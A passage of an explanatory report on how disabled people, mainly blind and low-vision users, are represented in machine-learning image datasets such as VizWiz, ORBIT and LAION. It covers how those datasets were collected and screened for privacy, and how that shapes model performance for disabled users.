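# Disabled people in machine-learning image datasets: how the data are made, labelled and used, and who is served worse

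## What representation in an image dataset means, and how its absence can harm

An image dataset is a collection of digital pictures used to train a computer program or to check what it has learned. Developers use these datasets to build phone apps that read food labels aloud, software that sorts holiday photos, and systems that detect pedestrians for self-driving cars. Disabled people took few of the pictures in the largest datasets, and few of the pictures show them or the equipment they use. Researchers who study this mostly work with blind and low-vision people (those with no sight, or with sight loss that glasses do not correct), and their findings apply only partly to other disabilities.

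Most datasets pair each picture with a label, a word or sentence describing what the picture shows. Some labels come from crowdworkers, people whom a company or laboratory pays per task online. Others come from text that appeared next to the picture on a web page. Developers then divide the labelled pictures into a training set and a test set. The program, usually called a model, adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the labels in the training set. The developers then run the model on the test set, which they kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of test pictures it gets right.

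A group can be missing from the training set, the test set or both. A model trained without pictures of the group has little chance to learn what its members look like. If the test set lacks those pictures too, the model can fail on the group without anyone noticing. Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues consider both gaps a fundamental source of unequal performance in *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022).

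### Why the web supplies mostly sighted people's pictures

Labelling by hand is slow, which kept older datasets small. MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, has about 330,000 image-text pairs. Newer models need hundreds of millions, so their developers collected them from the web.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, built one such web-crawled dataset from a public archive of web pages. They searched each page's code for pictures with alt text, the written description that a site's owner can attach to a picture. They discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image. They then used a model called CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text and removed the pairs with low scores, which cut some 50 billion pairs by around 90%, to 5.85 billion.

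Alt text, which supplies labels for image datasets, exists largely for blind people, whose screen readers read it aloud. Yet their own photographs rarely appear in the datasets. The labels are also not very good. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page pictures had no alt text. Of the pictures that did, 10.9% had useless text such as "blank". Site owners also write much of their alt text for search engines.

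No step in this procedure checks who took a picture, but people have already selected the pictures by choosing what to post. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that web pictures have been judged "worthy to upload to the internet". According to Microsoft's *Shrinking the 'data desert'*, an article about the company's accessibility research, sighted people took most of them, with the item of interest centred and in focus. A blind person who takes a photo to find out which tin they are holding seldom has a reason to publish it.

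### What CLIP and vision-language models do

CLIP is a family of models that score how well a picture and a text match. It has two parts, called encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a long list of numbers, a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector *v* and the text's vector *t*:

cos(*v*, *t*) = (*v* · *t*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖)

The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the closer the score is to 1. Training raises the score of each picture with its own caption and lowers its score with other pictures' captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet for this training. To name an object, CLIP compares the photo with several candidate texts, say "guide cane" and "umbrella", and picks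 the one with the highest score. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition because the model needs no example pictures of the candidates. In few-shot recognition, the model gets a few example pictures.

When CLIP is used to filter a dataset, its weaknesses can pass into that dataset. English image-text pairs needed a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.28 to stay in LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues examined the same kind of filter on DataComp, another web-crawled dataset, and found that it dropped material about LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries more often than average. Some of these groups were already scarce before filtering. The audit did not measure disability, so a similar effect for disabled people is only a suspicion. It is based on *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023), which found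 that CLIP recognizes objects such as guide canes less well than common objects.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and writes text, such as a description of a photo or an answer to a question about it. ChatGPT, Gemini and the assistant Be My AI all run on models of this type. A typical one has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which composes the reply from those numbers and the user's question. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) found that the most common encoders were trained the way CLIP was, and that many newer models use a close variant. What CLIP-style training misses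 can therefore also be missing from an assistant's replies. Only testing can show how much is missing, because that depends on the product and on what else its maker trained it on.

### Pictures by disabled people and pictures of them

"Representation" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean that a dataset contains pictures taken by disabled people, or that it contains pictures of disabled people or of objects that assist them ("disability objects"), such as a guide cane or a Braille display.

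Blind people took the photos in VizWiz and sent them to an app with questions, but very few of the photos show disabled people or the objects they use. To protect privacy, the dataset's builders removed pictures that showed any part of a person's face. Massiceti and colleagues note that a later version, sorted into 200 kinds of object, has no category for a disability object. A news photo of a wheelchair user taken by a photographer who walks shows a disabled person, but not from a wheelchair user's perspective. For ORBIT, blind and low-vision people filmed their own belongings, including guide canes, so the dataset contains both their perspective and the objects they use.

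The two gaps cause different failures. A model trained on few photos taken by blind people may recognise a soup tin in a clear picture but miss one that is dark, blurred and half outside the frame. A model trained on very few images of Braille note-takers may miss one even in a flawless studio shot. Someone who photographs their own note-taker in bad light faces both problems, and reducing one would not fix the other.

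Gaps in an image dataset can endanger people who never use the system trained on it. Microsoft's article gives the example of a pedestrian detector that might not recognise wheelchair users as something to avoid because its training data included none. Kamikubo and colleagues describe a simulation by the researcher Jutta Treviranus in which models for self-driving cars ran over a person who pushed their wheelchair backwards. Adding examples of wheelchair users to the training data made the models fail with more confidence. Treviranus suspected that moving backwards was still too rare in the data. A dataset can therefore include a group but omit some of the ways its members move or live.

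### One photo, from phone to answer

Blind people often take photos to find out what is in front of the camera, whereas sighted people mostly take them to keep or to show. Questions in VizWiz include what type of soup this is, what temperature the oven is set to and whom a letter is for. At first, paid workers or volunteers answered such questions, and many blind people still rely on them. But a human answer can take minutes, may cost money and can require showing a stranger your post or credit card. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States. Of these, 77% used AI tools at least weekly to identify products, and 50% used remote sighted helpers that often. Everyone surveyed already used AI to describe pictures, so the figures cannot be generalised to all blind people.

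A blind man who photographs a tin in his kitchen to ask which soup it is cannot check the shot on the screen. His finger may cover the lens, or the tin may face the wrong way. If the photo doesn't show the label, nobody who looks at it can tell him which soup he has.

The photo may later enter a dataset, though it probably will not. Over four years the VizWiz app collected 72,205 questions with photos. Users agreed to share 48,169 of them, and Gurari and colleagues released 31,173. They dropped 7,477 for lack of a usable spoken question, and others because the photo showed a face, an address or a bank card. Poor image quality can also exclude a photo before anyone tries to label it. In-house reviewers removed 578 photos so poor that they could not rule out private details becoming visible if someone sharpened them.

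Ten crowdworkers then labelled each remaining question, either by answering it or by replying that the image was unsuitable or the question unanswerable. The dataset therefore records only what these sighted strangers could make out about the tin on a screen. They judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable.

A developer then has to decide whether to train on the photo. Garg and colleagues observe that researchers have often treated low-quality pictures as edge cases and left them out of their analyses. Even when such pictures are kept, they are few. The whole 2018 release of VizWiz would make up about one picture in 188,000 if it were added to LAION-5B.

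A year later the man photographs another tin, this time with an AI app. If the vision encoder loses the small print, the language model may report that the label is unreadable, or it may generate a likely flavour, which the phone will read out in the same voice as a correct answer. If the label is reported as unreadable, he has to try again. A wrong flavour can spoil his dinner, and a similar mistake with a box of medicine could be much more serious.

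### Two kinds of harm

What happens to this man is a quality-of-service harm: a system works worse for one group of users than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks on harms from algorithms, names disability as one of the categories along which this happens. The effects it lists include extra labour (here, retaking a photo five times), loss of the service, and alienation, the sense that a product was made for somebody else.

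A system does representational harm when it stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group, even if it serves every user with equal accuracy. Erasure is the kind of representational harm most directly related to missing data. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a paper on image-tagging software, counts it as erasure when a system fails to tag objects or activities closely tied to a group's identity. By that definition, a captioning system that calls a guide cane a stick does representational harm to blind people, whoever reads the caption.

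Worse service and representational harm do not correspond neatly to missing photos by disabled people and missing photos of them, respectively. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) separates the people in a picture from the people who receive its caption, and studies only harm to the people in the picture. But the person pictured and the person receiving the caption can be the same. A blind woman whose app cannot find her cane gets worse service, and the same error leaves her cane out of the model's description of the world.

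Including disabled people in datasets also carries risks. Kamikubo, Dwivedi and Kacorri (2021), in *Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging*, warn that data collected to help disabled people can also be used to detect who is disabled, which could affect their jobs or healthcare. A group whose pictures are missing may therefore want them included only under certain conditions.

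### How an average hides a gap

Take an invented test set of 1,000 photos, 950 by sighted people and 50 by blind people, and two models.

| Photos by | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sighted people | 950 | 912 (96%) | 931 (98%) |
| Blind people | 50 | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 942 (94.2%) | 956 (95.6%) |

Model B has higher overall accuracy than model A, and both score well. But model A's accuracy is 36 percentage points lower on blind people's photos than on the other photos, and model B's is 48 points lower. A company that switched from A to B would report progress while its blind users got more wrong answers than before. This can happen because blind people's photos make up 5% of the test, so a 10-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. A model that got all 50 of those photos wrong could still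 reach 95% overall.

Percentage points, the difference between two percentages, can make a gap look milder. Model A errs on 4% of sighted people's photos and 40% of blind people's, a gap of 36 percentage points, which means it errs ten times as often on blind people's photos. Fifty photos are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the model gets 30 out of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, so a small test set makes it harder to tell how large the gap is.

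Results can also be split by photo quality instead of by photographer. Garg and colleagues did this using only photos by blind and low-vision people. Their best model was right on 98% of the photos without flaws such as blur or bad framing, and on 75% of those with them. Either split requires someone to have recorded the relevant property. LAION-5B's information about each picture includes its web address, size and CLIP score, but nothing about the photographer, so nobody can split results on it by disability.

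### Whose pictures researchers have

To make such a split for disabled people, researchers need accessibility datasets, whose data come from disabled people or older adults. *AccessShare* (Kamikubo, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, 2024) describes blind people as among the most represented contributors to public accessibility datasets, citing a 2021 review. In that review, though, only 11 of the 137 accessibility datasets came from blind or low-vision people, compared with 44 from deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 44 from people with cognitive conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

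Anyone can download 7 of the 11 datasets from blind people. VizWiz alone drew on 11,045 app users, whereas the median dataset in the review had 20 contributors. Blind contributors mostly took the pictures themselves. Pictures from deaf and autistic people tend to show the contributors, either their hands as they sign or their faces as they talk with an adult or a robot, and most serve narrow research tasks. There is therefore much less evidence on how everyday image models work for people with disabilities other than blindness. None of the datasets from people with learning or developmental disabilities was available to outsiders, and the reviewers found no dataset from deafblind people.

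## How datasets are collected from disabled people: reports by builders and contributors

Researchers have obtained blind people's pictures in two main ways. VizWiz uses photos from a service that blind people were already using for their own purposes. For ORBIT, a research team recruited blind and low-vision people to film their belongings. The builders of both datasets have published detailed accounts, which are good evidence of what is feasible and what resources it takes. Separate tests are needed to show whether models trained on the data serve blind people better.

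### VizWiz: photos sent to a helper

The VizWiz app came out for iPhone and Android in May 2011. A user took a photo, recorded a spoken question about it, and got an answer from crowdworkers, from the company IQ Engines, or through Facebook, Twitter or email. Users took the photos to get answers, and the researchers only later decided to make a dataset from them. They left out every question from users who had not agreed to anonymous sharing, about a third of the total.

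Gurari and colleagues then removed information that could identify the people who had asked the questions. They paid crowdworkers to transcribe the spoken questions so that the voices could be left out, and re-saved every picture to remove hidden data such as where it was taken. Crowdworkers next flagged pictures that could identify someone, and two team members checked the rest against a stricter list. For example, they removed pictures showing postcodes or local restaurant menus, because some libraries keep lists of local blind members, and someone could combine such a list with the location to work out who took the photo.

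| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
| --- | --- |
| No usable question (fewer than two words) | 7,477 |
| Crowdworkers saw identifying information | 4,626 |
| Researchers saw identifying information | 895 |
| Cluttered scene that might contain some | 725 |
| Poor picture that might reveal some if enhanced | 578 |
| Clue to the user's location | 377 |
| Indecent content, such as nudity | 55 |
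| Other | 63 |
| Total | 14,796 |

Half of the removals were unrelated to privacy. Together, the removals would leave 33,373 questions, about 2,200 more than the 31,173 released, so some others must also have been left out.

The team also replaced the answers users had received. Those had come through many channels, and the researchers wanted answers for training a model that were all collected in the same way. As a result, the answers in the dataset don't show whether users got the help they wanted. Crowdworkers later labelled the pictures for quality flaws such as blur.

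Papers give the size of VizWiz as either 31,173 pictures, all with a question, or 39,181, which includes pictures that users sent for a description. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* presents the larger collection, with five captions for each picture. Later papers often credit the 31,173 pictures to 11,045 people, but the true number must be smaller, because 11,045 counts everyone who used the app, including those who refused to share.

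### ORBIT: videos made to order

A general object recognizer may be able to find "keys", but it can't tell a user's keys from a flatmate's. A teachable object recognizer is an app that learns a user's own objects from a few pictures or videos the user takes. To develop one, researchers need several recordings of each object, made by its owner and labelled with its name. VizWiz lacks such recordings because its users mostly photographed an object only once.

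In *Disability-first Dataset Creation*, Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) describe how they collected such recordings. By "disability-first" they mean work that serves disabled people first and may later benefit everyone else. Developers usually build a dataset for the general public and adapt it for disabled people afterwards. For ORBIT, the team designed the procedure around blind contributors from the start, with an app that works with a screen reader and gives sounds and vibrations during filming.

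They also decided to ask for video. At 30 frames a second, some frames will probably show the object even if the collector aims badly, and the collector doesn't have to take one photo after another. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) call this a hypothesis in *ORBIT*. The pilot did not test it, since nobody took stills for comparison.

For the pilot, researchers visited eight blind and low-vision people at home for 90 minutes each. Each person filmed five objects with their own phone, which produced 193 videos, according to the ORBIT project's website. The participants tried two filming techniques, zooming out and rotating. When zooming out, the person starts with the phone very close to the object and slowly moves it away, which helps with framing. When rotating, the person turns the object, or walks around it if it's large, to show the sides that distinguish it from similar things.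 Both techniques kept the object in frame, and the researchers saw no blurred or badly lit objects. Theodorou and colleagues suspect this was partly due to good iPhone cameras or to the researcher's presence in the room.

The team then combined the two. The collector rests one hand beside the object as an anchor and holds the phone close to it with the other. They start recording and draw the phone back to the body at shoulder height. Then they turn the object, return the phone to the anchor hand and repeat until the video shows several sides.

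Each object needed both clean and cluttered videos. The app learns from the clean videos, which show the object alone on a bare surface. Researchers use the cluttered videos, which show the object among at least five other things, to test whether the app can recognize it in ordinary surroundings.

### What the work demanded of collectors

Collectors were asked for eight videos of each of ten objects, and 80 videos per person proved too many. In the first phase, 64 people dropped out after showing interest, 43 after receiving the instructions and 21 after downloading the app. Of the 48 who contributed, only two completed all ten objects, and 17 completed none. Collectors told the team that they had studied the instructions at length and still couldn't remember them. Some worried about quality and filmed the same object repeatedly. Others (17%) recorded no cluttered videos, which were needed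 to test a model, so their clean videos went unused.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | May to July 2020 | October to November 2020, January 2021 |
| Collectors from | United Kingdom | Several English-speaking countries |
| Objects requested | 10, at least 2 of them large | 5 |
| Clean videos per object | 6 | 5 |
| Cluttered videos per object | 1 zooming out, 1 panning | 2 zooming out |
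| Reward | £50 voucher | £25, at first as a donation to charity |
| Collectors sought | 100 | 125 (originally 300) |
| Collectors who contributed | 48 | 52 |
| Videos | 3,448 | 1,380 |

The researchers trained a model on reduced versions of the first phase's data to find out what they could stop asking collectors for. The model did as well with four clean videos per object as with six. Training on only five objects per person lowered its accuracy from 46% to 41%, which the team accepted to reduce the collectors' work.

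They also dropped panning, in which the collector sweeps the phone across a scene. The object was out of view for most of a panning video, and the model did much worse on these videos. Dropping them made the dataset easier to use but less realistic, since some people in the pilot had panned without being told to, and a person looking for lost keys would probably do much the same.

The change in payment went less well. The first volunteers had seemed to be keen users of AI apps who already saw the value of the data, so in the second phase the team stressed the benefit to the community and gave the money to charity. Several collectors complained that they wanted to be paid. In January 2021 a charity took over recruitment and gave each person who finished the equivalent of £25. Fewer people took part than the charity had expected, but those who did were more likely to finish.

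A sighted researcher on the project watched every video to check that it showed the object and nothing private or offensive. The checks took about an hour per 100 videos. If a video failed, the collector had to film it again.

### From 97 collectors to 67 users

The full ORBIT release contains 4,733 videos of 588 objects, filmed by 97 collectors. The totals from the two phases are slightly higher for both videos and collectors. Most researchers use a smaller version, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of data and rules for comparing models.

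Massiceti and colleagues made the benchmark in three steps. They removed all 504 panning videos, which cost them no collectors. Then they removed 20 videos shorter than a second, presumably mistakes. Finally they required at least two clean videos and one cluttered video of every object. This last rule removed 387 videos and 101 objects, and with them 20 people who had no qualifying object left. What remained was 3,822 videos of 486 objects by 77 collectors. (The object counts don't quite add up: the subtraction gives 483.)

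A fifth of the contributors are missing from the version of the dataset that researchers use to compare models, because they did not complete the procedure for even one object. If they stopped because filming was hard for them, the benchmark leaves out some of the people for whom a recognizer is most likely to fail. Nobody can check this from the dataset, because it contains no information about contributors' sight, age or experience.

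Some papers give the number of ORBIT users as 67 instead of 77. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell one person's objects apart, which requires more than one object, and twelve of the 77 collectors had contributed only one. To keep their videos, the team merged these collectors with each other, or with people who had two objects, until every "user" had at least three. Some of the 67 users are therefore several people combined. Their objects come from different homes, so the backgrounds could make the objects easier to tell apart.

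A few prolific collectors can also distort the results. One of the 17 users reserved for testing recorded about ten times as many cluttered videos per object as the average. Because the benchmark pools all cluttered videos, Massiceti and colleagues warn that the scores probably give this person's videos too much weight, and they suggest also reporting results for each user.

### The same procedure in India

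ORBIT's collectors needed a recent iPhone or iPad and a stable internet connection, and most came through charities in the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and Australia. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes using the procedure in India, which has the world's largest blind population. Over 90% of smartphone users there have Android phones, so the team rewrote the app for Android and added Hindi. Between July and December 2023, 12 blind and low-vision collectors recorded 587 videos of 76 objects. They could choose either 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of the app's object-finding feature.

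The Indian team saved collectors some refilming by blurring faces and documents, where ORBIT had usually rejected the whole video. But it also checked framing, lighting and obstruction, and could ask for a replacement if a video fell short. ORBIT's written rule required only that the object be visible at some point, so that models would have to handle realistic footage. Stricter checks make data easier to learn from but less like the footage the app will receive in use. The paper does not test any model on the Indian videos, so whether they improve a recognizer is an open question.

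### One app's users, or one team's instructions

VizWiz reflects the people who used one app in the four years after its launch, who had smartphones fairly early and were willing to send photos to strangers. They asked questions a remote helper could answer, and often waited minutes for the reply. Someone whose AI assistant answers in seconds may well ask different questions, and more of them. Screening also removed photos of prescriptions, letters and bank cards, which blind people have good reason to want read to them. VizWiz is still the better source for learning what photos look like when a blind person needs an answer, because nobody told its users how to hold the phone.

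ORBIT's videos reflect its instructions. The collectors knew where the object was, usually because they had put it there themselves, and it is in view for about 95% of the average cluttered video. Someone hunting for lost keys would have them in view for much less of the time. In the second phase, some collectors filmed at night in very low light, and the team asked them to film again, even though its rule on quality was lenient. But a totally blind person doesn't need a light to look for their keys, so they may film in the dark in daily life. A test on ORBIT therefore probably understates how hard the task is in everyday use.

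The instructions also influenced what people filmed. They gave a white cane as an example, and canes were among the most common objects in the first phase. When the team later put more effort into suggesting things to film, the recordings included a guide dog and some dog waste. ORBIT is therefore a poor guide to how often blind people want a given object recognized. Its advantage is having several labelled recordings of each object by the same person, which a by-product dataset like VizWiz is unlikely to include.

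### Private things in view

Both teams spent much of their effort on keeping private information out. In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) examined 13,626 pictures missing from the first VizWiz release because they had no question or because reviewers had flagged them. They found and outlined private content in 5,537 of these pictures, about 12% of the 44,799 pictures in total (those in the first release and the missing ones combined). Private text appeared most often on papers, computer screens and letters, and most of the private objects were faces.

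Many users had shown the private content on purpose. Of 1,403 private pictures that came with a question, 62% asked about the private content itself, including 58 of the 59 pictures of pregnancy tests and 114 of the 137 pictures of pill bottles and boxes. Faces, framed photographs and number plates had mostly got into the picture by accident, since in more than 80% of cases the question could be answered without them. An app that told users to retake every private photo would help with a stray face in the background, but not when someone needs to know which pills they are holding.

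To publish these pictures, the researchers cut out the private content and filled the holes with computer-generated content. They cut and filled the same shapes in the harmless pictures, so that a model could not identify private pictures just by their patches. The patched pictures were less useful than the originals for training models to detect private pictures. The team measured detection by average precision, which is high when a model ranks private pictures above harmless ones. A model trained only on patched pictures scored under 70%, compared with about 80% for one trained on the originals, which the team could not release.

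*Disability-first design and creation of a dataset showing private visual information*, by Sharma, Stangl and colleagues, describes BIV-Priv, a dataset in which blind people photographed props in place of private items so that no real patient or account holder was exposed. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024) followed with 1,028 pictures and outlines around 16 kinds of private object. Researchers can use these pictures to study a pill bottle with its label intact. But the photos were staged, and the people who took them did not need to find out what the pills were.

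### What blind contributors say about sharing

Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023), in *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, interviewed 13 blind people who had to decide whether to let the researchers put their photos in a public dataset. Each had just worn camera glasses at home to train a recognizer on six objects, taking about 222 photos on average.

Most of the 13 interviewees were in favour of sharing. Unprompted, ten named a benefit and only four named a risk. When the interviewers described an algorithm that could detect from a photo that the photographer was blind, 11 were still not overly concerned. A 71-year-old man was fine with people knowing he had photographed crisps, "as long as they don't take my credit cards". A lawyer didn't want potential employers to learn that she was in the dataset.

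Their comfort with sharing a photo depended on what was in it. On a scale from 1 (not comfortable at all) to 7 (very comfortable), the median for letting anyone download photos was 6 for food or appliances and 3 for medication. Photos taken at home scored 6 if nobody else was in them and 4 if family members were. Photos taken at work or school with other people in view scored 2, partly because those people had not consented. Limiting access to approved researchers raised the scores for medication and for bystanders at work by only one point each.

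The participants also distrusted companies, small start-ups most of all, although 11 of the 13 already used apps such as Seeing AI and Be My Eyes. They were reluctant to attach details such as race or income to their photos, often because they couldn't see why a recognizer would need this information. Without such details, though, researchers can't check whether a model works worse for some blind people than for others.

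These are the views of a few people who had mostly photographed groceries. Some came from the laboratory's own mailing list and may have trusted the researchers more than a stranger would. People with less visible disabilities may feel differently. Kamikubo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with conditions such as ADHD worried more about others finding out about their condition.

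Ten of the 13 took part in a further study, by Kamikubo and colleagues, of how much contributors knew about what they were sharing. The researchers see a weakness in earlier disability-first projects, where sighted staff inspected the pictures and decided what was safe to publish, while the blind contributor was told only that something needed retaking. Their alternative, AccessShare, is a web page where contributors can review their own photos with a screen reader. Software describes each photo, noting, for example, a face, a hand, blur or a cropped object.

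Participants did not know enough about their photos to make an informed decision about sharing them. Two spent at least an hour checking their photos, one of them with a sighted relative, and found nothing to worry about. Yet recognizable faces, such as those in family pictures on a bookshelf, appeared in 87% of one person's photos and 52% of the other's. When the researchers mentioned this, the first asked them to leave out the photos with faces, and the second still shared everything. Another participant had planned to share her photos but refused after learning that framed family pictures were visible in all of them. Four people shared all their photos, three shared some and three shared none. One of the three who refused said the descriptions were too unreliable to base a decision on, and another wanted to know what others would do with the data.

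The way the researchers asked for consent also mattered. They emailed all ten people a link to their photos and asked them to decide, but only two replied. The other eight decided while talking to a researcher, who could tell them what was in the background and offer options they hadn't thought of, such as sharing only some of the photos. ORBIT's collectors, by contrast, gave consent in the app before they filmed anything.

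Six of the ten participants were reluctant to share photos because they didn't want to spoil the research with "bad" pictures, not because of privacy. AccessShare had flagged some of their photos as blurred or badly framed. One participant had already worked out how to take better photos next time by removing the glass table, keeping his hand out of the way and centring the object. A recognizer trained only on such carefully composed photos would be poorly suited to the ones its users take outside a study.

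## Counts of who and what the datasets contain

Each builder's account covers a single dataset, so researchers have also counted across many datasets to learn how scarce disabled people and their equipment are more generally. Because nobody can look through billions of pictures, they have mostly counted what appears in documentation, captions and lists of labels.

### Who contributes to accessibility datasets

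Kamikubo and colleagues (2022) examined 190 accessibility datasets dating from 1984 to 2021, all from IncluSet, a catalogue that researchers had compiled by hand over several years. Only some of the datasets contain pictures. Others contain speech, eye movements or finger strokes on a touchscreen. The contributors have many different disabilities. Three annotators read each dataset's papers, web pages and data files and noted the contributors' age, gender and race, and how the builders had obtained this information. At least two annotators reviewed each dataset.

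Anyone can download about 84 of the 190 datasets, and the builders of another 41 share them on request. The remaining 65 are known only from academic papers, with no indication that the builders meant to share the data.

| | Datasets reporting it | What they report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 89 (47%) | 6,050 people with an average age of 43.6 |
| Gender | 103 (54%) | 5,598 people; the average dataset has 60% men and boys, 40% women and girls |
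| Race or ethnicity | 9 (5%) | Categories too inconsistent to combine |

Another 71 datasets (37%) report none of these, nor education. The averages therefore describe only the better-documented datasets, and they hide large differences between disabilities. Women and girls make up 33% of contributors in the average autism dataset and 28% in the average dataset on developmental disabilities. Kamikubo and colleagues link the autism figure to diagnostic criteria that miss many autistic women. In datasets from blind and low-vision people, 50.2% of contributors are women.

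The datasets cover older people relatively well. Almost half of those that report age include someone aged 65 or over, whereas mainstream AI datasets lean towards younger adults. But two thirds of the datasets from blind and low-vision people give no ages. Many of these came from apps with thousands of users, and the builders may not have known the users' ages or may have withheld them for privacy. Without ages, outsiders can't tell whether these datasets include older blind people, which would be useful to know because sight loss becomes more common with age.

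Kamikubo and colleagues say it is often unclear whether the gender or race recorded in a dataset came from the contributors themselves or from a researcher's judgement, but they give no overall count. Few datasets are documented as using self-reported details. Three contain ages estimated from the records of people who used the search engine Bing, and some researchers judged signers' gender by watching their YouTube videos. Kamikubo and colleagues excluded such guesses from their analysis. None of the nine datasets that included race came with an explanation of who had classified the contributors. Another dataset's spreadsheet had a "1" in the race column for every participant, with no key to what it meant.

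Builders reported at least one of these details for 69% of the datasets that outsiders cannot obtain and 57% of the datasets anyone can download. Builders who publish their data have a good reason to withhold personal details, since these could help someone identify a disabled contributor.

Work on fairness in mainstream datasets has mostly focused on characteristics other than disability. FairFace, for example, is a set of face pictures balanced by race, gender and age, which does not help reveal a gap between disabled and non-disabled people.

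### Disability objects in web captions

Web-crawled datasets come with no information about who took the pictures, so Massiceti and colleagues counted what the captions mention. They searched about 4.1 billion captions in LAION-400M, LAION-2B (the English part of LAION-5B) and DataComp-1B. To choose search terms, they sorted the objects people had filmed for ORBIT into disability objects and others, grouped similar objects into clusters, such as all guide canes, and gave each cluster several names. They then looked for those names among the noun phrases that software had extracted from the captions.

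They concluded that disability objects occur 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. For LAION-2B, they counted 70,939 mentions of disability objects under 222 names, and 1,550,043 mentions of other objects under 312 names. The ratio compares the average number of mentions per name:

(1,550,043 / 312) ÷ (70,939 / 222) ≈ 4,968 ÷ 320 ≈ 15.5

This comparison is unfair because each everyday cluster got two names, while disability clusters got up to 16, according to the supplement by Massiceti and colleagues. The team added names because its early searches found so few disability objects. Many of the additions are phrases hardly anyone would write, such as "speech-enabled labelling tool". These match almost nothing but still increase the number that the mentions are divided by, which makes disability objects look rarer.

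The supplement also gives a count for each cluster. There are 13 disability clusters and 110 others. Dividing by the number of clusters instead of the number of names lowers the ratio to 2.6, which would be much less striking.

That figure is misleading too, because one cluster, spectacles, accounts for 96% of mentions of disability objects. Its names include "glass", "frame" and "optical", so it would also cover picture frames and glass vases. "Glass" also appears in the everyday cluster for drinking glasses. Without spectacles, the remaining 12 disability clusters average 231 mentions each, and the ratio rises to 61. Comparing medians, the middle values when the clusters are ranked by count, gives much the same answer without removing any clusters.

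| Comparison in LAION-2B | Disability objects | Other objects | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average per name, as published | 320 | 4,968 | 15.5 |
| Average per cluster | 5,457 | 14,091 | 2.6 |
| Average per cluster, without spectacles | 231 | 14,091 | 61 |
| Median cluster | 79 | 4,703 | 60 |
| Median cluster, only clusters without a one-word name | 8 | 42 | 5 |

The last row is there because the search seems to have missed most names made of two nouns. According to the supplement's outline of the code, the software kept phrases made up of any number of adjectives and one noun. "White cane" fits this pattern, but "phone charger" doesn't, unless the software mistakes "phone" for an adjective. The results suggest that the code did work this way. Phone chargers turn up only 13 times in all of LAION-2B and guide canes 79 times, although the web very likely has more captions about phone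 chargers.

This matters for the comparison because most everyday clusters have a one-word name, such as "bag" or "door", but seven of the 13 disability clusters do not. Among clusters without a one-word name, the median is 8 mentions for the seven disability clusters and 42 for the 34 others. This roughly fivefold difference is based on small numbers, but it compares objects that the search was about equally likely to miss.

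The object counts are probably counts of different phrases rather than of mentions, so "red car" counts once however many captions contain it. If they counted mentions, cars and vehicles together would come up only 84,568 times in LAION-2B, where the word "man" alone occurs 21 million times. LAION-2B also has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but less than four times as many different ones, and the object counts grew less than fourfold too.

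Disability objects are rarer in every comparison, but how much rarer depends heavily on the method, and the published figure of 16 to 17 should not be taken as a measurement of the difference. Still, in 2.3 billion captions, the search found Braille readers only 8 times, liquid level sensors 5 times and digital book readers twice. Even if it missed most mentions, these objects are unlikely to be common.

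Captions are also an imperfect guide to what pictures show. A photo of a woman crossing the road with a guide cane may be captioned with only her name. The phrase "white cane" could describe a garden chair, and "magnifying glass" could refer to a website's search icon. Someone would have to look at a sample of the pictures to find out how often the objects appear.

Few people own a Braille display and nearly everyone owns a bag, so Braille displays would be rare even in a dataset that mirrored the world perfectly. The low counts of disability objects alone therefore don't show that the web under-represents disabled people relative to their numbers, though a model still needs examples of these objects to work for the people who own them. The counts also provide little information about disabilities other than blindness, because the list of objects came from the belongings of ORBIT's collectors.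 It includes hearing aids and inhalers but no wheelchairs.

Massiceti and colleagues also compared descriptive words and found materials mentioned about a quarter as often as colours. This is relevant to blind users, who might know their belongings by touch and ask an app for the leather bag rather than the brown one. But the same flaw probably affects this comparison, because colours are usually adjectives, while many materials are nouns, which the software would have split off from the object they describe. In LAION-2B, the adjective "wooden" was counted 73,016 times and the noun "leather" only 4,234 times.

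### Objects a blind pedestrian needs to know about

Datasets with hand-made labels are easier to check, because each has a fixed list of categories. In *Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024), Islam, Kabir and colleagues listed 90 objects that matter to blind and low-vision people on foot and looked for them in eight standard datasets.

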